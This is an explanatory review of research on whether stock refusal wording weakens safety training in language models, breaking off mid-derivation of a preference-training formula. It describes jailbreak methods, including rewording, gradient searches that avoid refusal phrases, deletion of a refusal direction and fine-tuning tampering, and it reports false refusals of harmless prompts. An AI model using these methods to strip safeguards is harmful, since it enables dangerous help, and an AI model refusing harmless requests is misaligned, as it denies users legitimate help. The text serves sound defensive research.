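# Uniform refusal wording and the robustness of safety training in language models

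## How language models learn to refuse and how refusals are attacked

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer one as an assistant train it further. This includes safety training, which aims to make the model refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon. Many of the resulting refusals have nearly the same wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's model o3 answered a dangerous request with only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A stock phrase like this is called a refusal template. Lexical uniformity is the degree to which a model's refusals share the same words, especially the same opening words. A jailbreak is an input, or a change to the model, that makes it comply with requests it learned to refuse. Whether uniform wording makes jailbreaks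 easier depends a good deal on how a model produces a sentence and on what the attacker has access to.

### Tokens and opening words

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training assistants, writes the probability of a whole sequence x as a product:

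P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Every factor after the first depends on all the tokens before it. The model generates replies in a conversation the same way, one token at a time. Software wraps each message in special markers that show who wrote it, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there, so a refusal starts with the choice of one token.

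That token separates refusals from answers surprisingly well. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), "I" opened the large majority of refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and almost none of its compliant answers, which most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%). Once a response begins with "I can't", a set of instructions is unlikely to follow, because instructions seldom followed such words in the training data. An opening like "To" makes a refusal unlikely for the same reason. This is the intuition behind the shallow alignment hypothesis. As Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, if an attacker gets past refusal in the first few steps of the response, the rest of the jailbreak becomes much easier.

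The opening of a response influences what follows but does not determine it, so a response can begin with a refusing word and still not be a complete refusal. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a coding model on harmful data and then scored how strongly it preferred to open with a refusal when given harmful requests. On 68 requests the score was between 0.6 and 0.9, a fairly strong preference, yet on 52 of those the model went on to produce harmful content. Because harmful training had already damaged this model, the result does not indicate how often an intact model would do the same.

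### Training a model to refuse

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, only trains the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It does not teach the model to refuse, or even to stop after answering. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which correctly completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 and then continues with a governor, a senator and some facts about the calendar.

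Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model by example. Developers collect prompts, pair each with the desired answer, and adjust the model's weights (the billions of stored numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. To teach refusal, they pair harmful prompts with refusals and mix in ordinary prompts with helpful answers. The mix in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) held 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 4,700 harmless ones with compliant answers, and the model being trained had generated all the answers. A much smaller share of refusals can be enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which training on data with about 5% refusals produced safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Leaving out the helpful answers can make a model refuse harmless prompts too. In *Arabic Safety Alignment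 as Selective Refusal* (2026), training on refusals alone made three of five models refuse more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two within thirty.

This training lowers the loss, a sum in which each token of the target answer contributes −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A target token at 1% adds about 4.6 to the loss, and one at 99% adds about 0.01. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, as Lambert explains, so that the model learns to produce responses rather than to predict what users type. Five thousand harmful prompts may cover five thousand topics, but if every refusal opens with "I'm sorry", the opening tokens contribute much the same correction five thousand times. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) attributes the fragility of refusal to the effect of this repetition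 on the network's internals.

Preference training usually comes next, and it works on pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a harmful prompt the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one complies. The older recipe uses such pairs to train a separate reward model, which scores answers, and then optimises the assistant against the scores. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and minimises this loss on each pair:

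−log σ( β · [ log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls when training raises the probability of y₁ relative to y₂, compared with the frozen copy. It depends only on this relative change, so it does not reward a well-written refusal as such. For example, in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, supervised training taught models how to refuse in fluent Hausa, though one of them then refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. DPO made the models better at judging when to refuse, but 94–95% of the refusals received a low rating for quality.

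The refusals in these pairs often come from the model itself. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) sampled three answers to each harmful prompt from the model in training and added one refusal that the model gave when a system instruction made it refuse. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) avoided refusals written by people because its model gave them low probability, and training towards them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. Training a model on its own refusals probably also reinforces the phrases it already favoured. Measurements are needed to establish how uniform refusals are and which stage makes them so.

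Stock refusals are no longer the only target of safety training. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI moved, with GPT-5, from a yes-or-no decision about the prompt to a judgement of the response. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and training reinforces those that score well, each answer's score is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety. An unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, and a curt refusal scores lower than one that gives a reason and offers an alternative.

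### What activations are

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer, and software turns the last list into probabilities for the next token. These lists are called activations. OLMo-2-1B, the small open model that Labunets studied, has 16 layers, and each list holds 2,048 numbers. The model computes new activations for every prompt, while its weights stay fixed after training. The activations at the last position before the response matter most for refusal, because the model uses them to produce the first token of its answer.

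Tian et al. shifted the activations at a single layer of a coding model away from refusal and left the prompts unchanged. The share of 30 harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from about 10% to 63%. Training can also change how a model computes refusals. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models by three methods and found that one method, training on chains of reasoning that justify a safety decision, gave all three models a distinct way of computing refusals. Two models whose refusals read alike may therefore compute them differently.

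### Three kinds of attacker

A prompt-only attacker types requests and reads the replies. The attacker can reword a request, use role-play or persuasion, translate the request, or ask again. Rewording can be enough. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 refuses a question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance but answers in full when the same question is phrased as an engineering exercise.

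In a gradient attack, the attacker uses a copy of the model to calculate how much a small change in each part of the input would change some loss. The list of these derivatives is the gradient. The attacker chooses a loss that falls as compliance becomes more probable, then uses the gradient to search for text that lowers it. Uniform refusal wording is relevant to whether the loss should also penalise refusal phrases. Because the search produces text, the attacker can also try the result on models whose weights they can't access.

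A tampering attacker alters the model by editing its activations while it runs or by changing its weights, for instance through further training. Labunets lists open models, insiders and theft among the realistic ways to get this access. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) adds services that let customers fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when nobody intends it to. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 trials across seven chat models, with a median rise of 22 percentage points in harmful compliance.

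A defence against one of these attackers need not help against another. Che and colleagues used eight methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose hazardous biology knowledge, then tried to restore it. The original model scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. After the best of the eight methods it scored 0.26, close to guessing. The strongest of five input attacks, which included gradient searches, raised the score only to 0.28, while the strongest tampering attack raised it to 0.66, close to its original level. These experiments tested knowledge removal rather than refusal, but the same team also attacked models with refusal training and found every safety-tuning method vulnerable to tampering. A defence that survives fine-tuning would probably also survive input attacks, because the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64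 of the 65 knowledge-removal models. All 65 descend from one Llama model, so this pattern may not hold for others.

For uniform refusals, then, the attacker depends on the question:

- Whether predictable refusal phrases help a search for adversarial text concerns the gradient attacker.
- Whether repeated openings concentrate refusal into something easy to delete concerns the tampering attacker.
- Whether refusals that give reasons hold up better concerns the tampering attacker first, and the prompt-only attacker as well.
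- Whether the place of a refusal matters more than its wording concerns all three, since a prompt, a gradient search or a round of fine-tuning can each carry a model past its opening words.

### Attack success rate and false refusal

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it obtains compliance. Someone or something has to decide what counts as compliance, and that judge is part of the measurement. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version like this, for n requests with up to K attempts at each:

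ASR = (1/n) · (number of requests for which the judge accepts at least one attempt)

Both K, the number of attempts, and the choice of judge can greatly change the result. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time. The judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tested them on three models. A judge that counted every response without a listed refusal phrase as a success scored this attack at 96.0%. A language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing scored it at 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of 50 final responses merely translated the request back into English.

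This flaw is awkward for a study of refusal wording because phrase matching relies on the uniformity under study. If a model learns to decline in fresh words, a phrase matcher will count it as jailbroken even when it has declined every time. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) gave up phrase matching because it undercounted refusals by an amount that varied with a model's style. An attack success rate from a phrase matcher is therefore weak evidence about varied refusals, whether the rate is high or low.

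Even with a sound judge, the attack success rate measures only how often a model complies with harmful requests. It doesn't measure false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request, often because it contains an alarming word. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B after safety training on the common pattern of a stock apology followed by an explanation. The model apologised and declined when asked "How do I blow up a balloon?", as it did when asked how to blow up a house. It complied with 2% of the harmful requests in a standard set, but with only 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest, a benchmark for false refusal. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but nobody could use it. So if a new style of refusal lowers the attack success rate, the false refusal rate is needed to tell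 whether the model has become more robust to attacks or just refuses more requests of every kind. Test sets for false refusal vary widely in size. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes XSTest as 250 safe prompts written by hand, and its successor OR-Bench as 80,000 prompts in ten categories.

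## Three views on whether uniform wording is a weakness

Researchers who connect stock refusals with safety draw three conclusions. Some hold that uniform wording causes part of the weakness in safety training. Others treat it as a symptom of a deeper fault, which would remain even if the model worded every refusal differently. Still others find uniform refusals useful because developers can measure and control them. These positions overlap more than they seem to, since much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing the claim that uniform refusals help attackers with the claim that varied refusals would stop them.

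### Uniform wording as a cause

The simplest argument compares the number of ways to refuse with the number of ways to comply. Instructions for forging a document share few words with instructions for making a poison, but a refusal of either request tends to open with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This matters to a gradient attacker's choice of loss. Earlier attacks rewarded an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is", which is only one of many ways to comply. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, proposed steering the search away from refusals as well, because refusals are "more constrained and predictable" than harmful responses. Their argument has three premises:

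1. A model can comply in too many ways for anyone to list.
2. It refuses in only a few ways, and an attacker can list those.
3. A response that avoids everything on the list will probably comply.

The third premise is the weakest. A response can avoid every refusal phrase and still be useless to the attacker. Zhou and colleagues give examples in which a model agreed and then changed the subject, or kept repeating its agreeable first sentence. If all three premises do hold, varied refusals should make the attacker's job harder, because the list of refusal phrases would be longer and each phrase would cover fewer of the model's refusals.

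Another version of the argument concerns the model's activations. Take the average activations on harmful requests and subtract the average on harmless ones. The result is the refusal direction, r. In direction removal, a tampering attacker deletes the part of each activation h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. On many models this suppresses refusal and leaves other abilities largely intact. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that the wording is to blame. Brief, formulaic refusals, in their hypothesis, leave "a concentrated activation signature" that an attacker can easily find and delete. Their remedy is the extended refusal, which consists of a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. They expect the richer response to spread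 the safety signal over many directions, so that deleting one doesn't remove it.

Labunets offers a mechanism for how wording could have this effect. Let h be the last-layer activation from which the model predicts its first token. The model scores each token k by comparing h with a stored vector w_k, and turns the scores into probabilities p_k. If the training refusal opens with token r, the gradient of the loss −log p_r with respect to h is

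g = Σ p_k w_k − w_r

Training lowers the loss by moving against the gradient, which here means towards w_r and away from the average of the vectors for the tokens the model currently expects. Identical openings therefore all pull towards the same vector, while varied openings pull towards several. Labunets conjectures that the repeated pulls help to build the refusal direction. The gradient formula is exact, but the inference from it to a refusal direction is not, because training changes weights, which all prompts share, and changes activations only indirectly. The derivation also covers only supervised fine-tuning and the first token of the response, so preference training could have a different effect.

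Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, study why further training on harmless data wears refusal away, even without an attacker. They attribute this forgetting to formulaic refusals, which they call an "outlier mode" because the original model assigns them low probability, measured by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token), and because their text hardly depends on the request. A model can learn such a response quickly, as it would any fixed sentence, and later training can overwrite it just as quickly. A response can contain "I can't" without being an outlier if the original model assigns it a fairly high probability and it addresses the particular request. Their account therefore gives little reason to expect much from replacing one stock phrase with twenty, since none of the twenty would address the particular request.

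### Uniform wording as a symptom

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, describe a possible shortcut in safety training. Even a pretrained model will usually continue a refusal once it has begun, so training can make a refusing opening more likely while barely changing the probabilities of later tokens. The result is shallow alignment, in which safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

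Qi and colleagues argue that standard training does little to correct this. People who write answers for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write one that starts giving harmful instructions and then refuses. If a model opens nearly every response to a harmful request with a refusal, reinforcement learning has almost no chance to penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

On this account, the stock opening matters because the shortcut works through it, but the fault is that safety training is too shallow. If a model had fifty different refusal openings with the same shortcut behind each, an attacker who got the model past any of them would still reach later tokens that safety training had barely affected.

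*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) traces the problem to training data in which refusals nearly always come at the start of the response, which it calls a refusal position bias. According to the paper, the model therefore has to decide from the request alone, which may not be enough if the request hides its purpose, for example inside a coding task. The model also doesn't learn to stop once it has begun to comply. The proposed remedy trains the model to produce a refusal at every point in a harmful response, and in that part of the training the refusal is always the word "sorry". This varies the position of the refusal but not its wording, which is nearly the opposite of what someone worried about stock phrases would recommend.

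*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* attributes the weakness to how refusal works inside the network. An electronic lock that opens when the power fails is fail-open, and one that stays shut is fail-closed. The paper argues that refusal in current models is fail-open because, although several internal features contribute to it, suppressing one is enough to make the model comply. It attributes this to ordinary training, which rewards refusing without constraining how the network does it. The proposed remedy is to find a refusal direction, delete it, train the model to refuse without it, and repeat with the next direction. The training responses are the model's own ordinary refusals, so any backup mechanisms come from this procedure rather than from new wording.

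This doesn't refute Labunets. Repeated openings might concentrate refusal under standard training, while a procedure that keeps deleting the concentrated refusal could force the model to build alternatives from the same phrases. If so, changing the words is not the only way to fix the structure, and perhaps not the best one.

### Uniform wording as an advantage

A developer may want to change how readily a model refuses after training it, or set this differently for different customers. The usual method is to train several models on different proportions of refusals, which is expensive. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) instead put one special token before every refusal in the training data and another before every ordinary answer. The model refuses when the probability of the refusal token exceeds a threshold T, so lowering T produces more refusals without retraining.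 With a separate token for each type of refusal, a developer can adjust safety refusals without changing, say, refusals of questions that lack necessary details. Every refusal now starts with an identical token, which is an extreme form of lexical uniformity, although the sentence after the token can still vary.

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, criticise ordinary safety training for spreading a model's safety behaviour over billions of parameters, which makes it hard to see why the model refused or to correct a mistake. They insert a "safety bit" halfway through the network, a variable that is 1 for helping and 0 for refusing. The network sets the bit based on the request, and a developer can read or override it. During training, they pair the same prompt once with a helpful answer and once with a refusal drawn from a set of templates, so that only the bit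 distinguishes the two cases. Stock phrases are sufficient here because the refusal only has to show how the bit is set.

Both designs deliberately gather refusal into one place, which worries people who think uniformity causes weakness. Feng and colleagues argue that a bit built into the network's computation is harder to remove than a direction found after training. But an attacker who has the weights doesn't need to remove the bit, because setting it to 1 is enough. This control therefore seems to benefit mainly developers who keep their weights private.

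Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs*, make the stronger claim that uniform refusals are themselves more secure. They describe training against harmful prompts as redirecting those prompts to a set of refusal patterns, and they recommend keeping the set small and standard. They base this on a comparison of nine models, in which the one with the most uniform refusals also refused most often, and they then trained smaller models towards fewer patterns. The comparison is weak evidence for their claim because more thorough safety training could produce both the uniformity and the high refusal rate. The prompts were also harmful requests rather than searches designed to exploit predictable wording.

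Standard phrases also make refusals easy to recognise automatically, though phrase matching has the problems already described. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes a related problem in safety guards, which are separate models that screen content. A guard may learn to treat refusal wording itself as a sign of safety.

### Helping an attacker and stopping one

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of harmful requests when a model always refuses in the same words, and on 60% when it varies them. Uniform wording raises the attack's success rate by 20 percentage points, but the attack still succeeds on most requests when the wording varies. Evidence that uniform refusals help an attacker therefore does not show that varying them would stop the attack.

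There are two reasons to expect such a gap. First, an attacker may never have relied on predictable refusals. A search that rewards only "Sure, here is" doesn't need a list of refusals, and neither does someone who rewords the request. Second, attackers can adapt by extending the list or by deleting several directions instead of one. Labunets tested only the deletion of a single direction and concedes that varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

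Varied wording may also not help if the first word stays the same. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes drawing each training refusal at random from 20 templates so that the model doesn't overfit to one pattern. But several of the templates, including "I can't assist with that" and "I must decline that request", open with "I". If Labunets is right about the first token, these templates would pull the activations in much the same direction as a single repeated phrase. A shallowly aligned model would have a similar problem even if all 20 openings differed.

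A new style of refusal may make a model more robust without showing that uniform wording was the original weakness, because a new style usually changes several things at once. An extended refusal is longer than a stock phrase, discusses the topic, gives a reason and declines later in the response. Zhang and colleagues recommend responses that differ from stock phrases in length, in probability under the original model and in how closely they follow the request. They acknowledge that their gradient measurements don't separate these factors. Testing the effect of wording requires changing the words while keeping the other factors constant.

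Much of the dispute disappears once we separate the two claims. Labunets accepts that uniform wording helps an attacker but doubts that varied wording is a sufficient defense. Someone who thinks alignment is shallow can agree on both points.

### Where the views part

Five disagreements remain, and evidence can bear on each of them:

- How uniform are refusals? All three views take a good deal of uniformity for granted. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes safety data in which varied prompts meet repetitive responses. If some models nevertheless decline in varied ways, the argument from predictable refusals doesn't apply to them.
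- Do attacks make use of the uniformity? Zhou and colleagues think a search gains from avoiding refusal phrases. If a search that only rewards an affirmative opening does equally well, predictability is of little value to a gradient attacker.
- Does wording shape the model's internal structure? Labunets and Abu Shairah and colleagues think it does. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* blames the training procedure instead.
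- Do reasons add anything? Abu Shairah and colleagues expect a reasoned refusal to disperse the safety signal, whereas Zhang and colleagues expect a reason to help when it fits the particular request. Kim and Kim, who separated the refusal statement (the sentence that declines) from the rationale that explains it, found that training on rationales alone mainly reduced false refusals and left resistance to jailbreaks about the same.
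- Does the place of a refusal matter more than its wording? If Qi and colleagues are right, a model that can break off with one stock "sorry" at any point should withstand more attacks than a model with many different openings and no way to stop later.

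## How uniform refusals are and where the uniformity arises

Attackers can exploit predictable refusals, and some widely used models from 2024 refused in nearly the same words again and again. Models from early 2026 usually give a reason and seldom apologise, although less is known about their exact wording. How uniform a model appears also depends on which words are compared, since its refusals can all start with the same word but be fairly varied in the third.

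### Measuring variety in wording

Token entropy measures how evenly a set of texts spreads its use of different tokens. If token i makes up a share pᵢ of all the tokens in the set, the entropy in bits is

H₁ = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A set with an entropy of H₁ is as varied as one that uses 2^H₁ different tokens equally often. The distinct n-gram rate is the number of different runs of n neighbouring tokens divided by the total number of such runs. The segmental type-token ratio is the number of different tokens in each segment of, say, 50 tokens, divided by 50 and averaged over all segments.

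Take four refusals of five words each, and treat every word as a token. Three read "I can't help with that" and the fourth reads "I can't assist with that". Of the twenty tokens, "I", "can't", "with" and "that" each occur four times, "help" three times and "assist" once. The entropy is therefore

H₁ = 4 × 0.2 log₂ 5 + 0.15 log₂(1/0.15) + 0.05 log₂ 20 ≈ 2.48 bits

Each of the four refusals contains four pairs of neighbouring words, which makes sixteen pairs. Six of these are distinct, so the distinct 2-gram rate is 6/16, or 0.375. The table compares this set with four identical refusals and with a varied set: "I can't help with that", "Sorry, that request is unsafe", "No, this could hurt someone" and "My answer here is no".

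| Four refusals | Token entropy (bits) | Distinct 2-gram rate | Entropy over whole refusals (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 2.32 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One word differs in one refusal | 2.48 | 0.375 | 0.81 |
| All different | 4.02 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The identical refusals still have a token entropy of 2.32 bits, because the sentence contains five different words. Token entropy measures the breadth of the vocabulary, and a long stock refusal can have a broad one. The distinct 2-gram rate is also flawed, because it falls as the set grows. A hundred thousand copies of the same five-word refusal contain 400,000 pairs, but only four distinct ones, so the rate is 0.00001. The segmental ratio avoids this problem but does not detect repetition between segments. One 50-word refusal repeated endlessly scores the same as a single copy.

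The last column treats each whole refusal as one item, which comes closest to within-refusal diversity, the variety among responses that refuse. Even this needs a prior step, which is to set aside the responses that comply. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability q. The entropy of its response then has three parts:

H(response) = H(q) + q · H(wording if it refuses) + (1 − q) · H(wording if it complies)

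H(q) is the entropy of the decision to refuse or answer, −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). A model that refuses half the time, always in the same sentence, and otherwise always gives the same answer has a total entropy of 1 bit. So does a model that always refuses and picks one of two sentences with equal probability, but the first model has no within-refusal diversity. Pooling all the responses would hide this difference, and could make a model look more varied just because a jailbreak sometimes works on it.

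### How repetitive safety training data are

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* applies these measures to the answers in three collections of safety training data, each with about 100,000 answers: WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and the safety part of the Tülu 3 mixture. The control is 100,000 ordinary answers, also from Tülu 3. The loss is normally computed only on the answers, so the figures for answers alone matter most.

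| Measure | WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix | Tülu 3 safety | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 9.18 | 11.11 | 10.05 | 12.05 |
| Distinct 2-gram rate | 0.048 | 0.152 | 0.103 | 0.205 |
| Distinct 3-gram rate | 0.408 | 0.541 | 0.312 | 0.716 |
| Segmental type-token ratio | 0.672 | 0.637 | 0.659 | 0.753 |

All three safety collections score below the control on every measure. If the entropies are in bits, WildJailbreak's answers are as varied as a choice among about 580 equally likely tokens, compared with about 4,200 for the control. The repetition is in the answers rather than the requests, since including the prompts raises WildGuardMix's entropy to 12.30, slightly above the control's 12.18.

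The gap in diversity between the safety answers and the control is smaller than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction reports an average entropy of about 9.2 and an average distinct 2-gram rate of 4.8% for the three safety collections, but those are the figures for WildJailbreak alone, which is the lowest on both measures. The actual averages are 10.11 and 10.1%, so the safety answers have about half the control's distinct 2-gram rate, not a quarter. Even this probably overstates the difference, because several of the control's most common three-token sequences are Spanish, such as the one for "however". A second language adds words and word pairs without making the answers in either language more varied.

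WildJailbreak's rank also depends on the measure. It is the least varied safety collection by entropy and distinct 2-grams, but the most varied by segmental ratio. Long answers that resemble one another would produce this pattern, and its most common sequences include list formatting and "it's important", both typical of long answers that give advice. Data like these can be repetitive without consisting of one-line refusals. In the Tülu 3 safety data, "I'm sorry" occurs 5,062 times. If that count covers all 100,000 or so answers, at most about one in twenty contains the phrase. The count may come from a smaller sample, though, since ", such as" occurs only 679 times in the control, which seems too few for 100,000 ordinary answers.

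The paper also reports that repetitive safety data cause false refusals, but its figures can't support this. In one table, "false refusal" rises from 0.63 to 0.97 as the share of safety data goes from none to all, and the paper treats the rise as harmful. In another, a column with the same name is marked as higher is better, and the paper's own method scores best on XSTest, with 0.86 against 0.51 for the ordinary model. That column must measure something like compliance with harmless requests. The first table is also puzzling, because a model trained without any safety data should not refuse 63% of harmless requests. Even if the figures were sound, they would not show that repetition causes false refusals, because the experiment varied the amount of safety data rather than how repetitive the data were.

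### Counting how models open their refusals

Training data are only indirect evidence of what a model will write, so counting its actual responses is better. Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, gave three models 2,000 harmful prompts and listed the ten most common five-token openings among each model's safe responses.

| Model | Commonest opening | Count | Ten commonest together | Minimum share of safe responses |
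|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I can't accommodate that request." | 249 | 1,119 | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | "It's important to note that" | 192 | 701 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "I'm sorry, but I cannot" | 240 | 576 | 29% |

The shares in the last column are minimums because Chae and colleagues don't report how many responses were safe. With one response per prompt, at most 2,000 could be safe, and each harmful response lowers that number. Mistral's true share is probably well above 35%, since it gave harmful answers far more often than the other two models in the paper's other tests.

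Llama's refusals are the most uniform, but mainly at the start. All ten of its openings begin with "I can't", so the first word has an entropy of zero within these 1,119 responses. The verb that follows varies among "accommodate", "fulfill", "support", "provide", "help", "do" and "assist", with an entropy of about 2.6 bits, equivalent to an even choice among six. The uniformity of the first word matters for the argument by Labunets, which concerns the first token. A list of refusal phrases would also need only one entry, "I can't", to cover all ten openings.

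Three of Mistral's ten openings are statements that it is important to note, clarify or remember something, rather than stock apologies. Some of the safe responses aren't refusals. Openings such as "I'm really sorry to hear", which appears in both Mistral's and Qwen's lists, are more likely to express sympathy with a user in distress.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that with Llama-3.1-8B, "I" opened 99.5% of 3,713 refusals to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but only 1.7% of the 32,967 other responses. With Qwen3-8B, either "I" or "As" (from "As a language model") opened 94.4% of 375 refusals and 0.8% of the other responses. But the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I can't", so they were more likely to miss refusals that opened differently. If 1% of Llama's other responses were refusals that the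 search missed, and none of them opened with "I", the 99.5% would fall to about 91%. That would still be very uniform, so the bias affects the exact figure more than the conclusion.

The best count of whole-sentence repetition comes from *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests. The sentence "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." made up 38.4% of all its responses, including those that complied. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to roughly 12% of the requests before any tampering, so if it refused all the others, the sentence made up about 44% of its refusals.

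### Refusals in newer models

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) compares how 16 models respond to 200 harmful prompts. Another model, GPT-5.5, labeled the responses, and its label for the reason given matched the human label in 72 of 77 sampled refusals. Three models mostly refused without giving a reason: GPT-4o in 92% of its refusals, Llama-3.1-8B in 77% and Llama-3.1-70B in 68%. These three are older than the other models, and their refusals often followed a template.

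Most of the other models gave reasons for their refusals. Across all 16, 70% of refusals appealed to harm, ethics or the law, and only 23% were bare. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, gave such a reason in 92% of its refusals. More than half of all refusals offered to help with something else, and 39% went on to provide a safer alternative. A response that provides one has to mention the subject of the request, so it can't consist entirely of a stock phrase.

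OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 0–4%. A list of refusal phrases built around "I'm sorry" would therefore miss most refusals by the newer models.

Newer models may still have stock openings. Li and colleagues labelled features such as apologies and reasons, but did not calculate how often the newer models repeat the same words. One of their examples from Claude Opus 4.6 opens with "I'm not going to help with this", which still begins with "I" and could be as much of a template as the apology it replaced. The refusals are also uniform in content, since 90% negate the request outright and no model softened a refusal with a hedge.

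Refusal style seems to depend more on how a developer trains a model than on the model's size. The two Llama models differed by an average of only 2.4 percentage points across the labelled features, although one is almost nine times as large as the other. Two sizes of Qwen3 differed much more, with apologies in 14% of the smaller model's refusals and 61% of the larger one's. Refusals also varied by subject, with the most sympathy in responses to requests about suicide and self-harm and the most explicit statements of refusal in responses to requests that involved sexual or violent crimes.

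Because refusal styles vary this much between models, uniform wording is more likely to come from training than from the task itself. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* attributes it partly to the task, since a refusal has to be direct, unambiguous and legally defensible, and there are only so many ways to write one. That may explain why refusals share a vocabulary, but not why GPT-4o used one identical sentence so often when most other models give reasons.

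### Copying skewed data

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the frequencies in its data without exaggerating them. Suppose a fraction f_k of the training refusals open with token k, and the model can't predict the opening from the request. If the model gives token k probability p_k, its average loss on the opening token is −Σ f_k log p_k, which is lowest when p_k = f_k for every token. So if 90% of the refusals open with "I", the model learns to open with "I" 90% of the time.

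Ordinary decisions about how to prepare a dataset can skew it. Kim and Kim, for instance, used a model to extract refusal statements from existing responses. If a response contained several, they instructed the model to select the one with "the strongest and generic refusal wording". This rule was sensible for an experiment on the parts of a refusal, but it also removes the more unusual sentences.

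Sampling can then exaggerate the skew. Developers often generate text at a temperature T below 1, which means raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.7, an opening with a probability of 90% appears about 96% of the time. If a developer trains the next model on those outputs and samples from it the same way, the figure rises to about 99%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the opening would appear every time even in the first model. Training models on their own refusals is common, so small differences in frequency could build up over several rounds even if nobody prefers one phrase to another.

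### How preference training narrows wording

Preference training can exaggerate a skew in a single round. As in the DPO loss, π₀ and π are the probabilities before and after this stage, and r(y) is the reward for response y. Standard methods look for the π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) to have the same value for every response, and solving for π gives

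π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The same formula appears as a lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025).

For two phrasings a and b of a refusal, Z cancels:

π(a) / π(b) = ( π₀(a) / π₀(b) ) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

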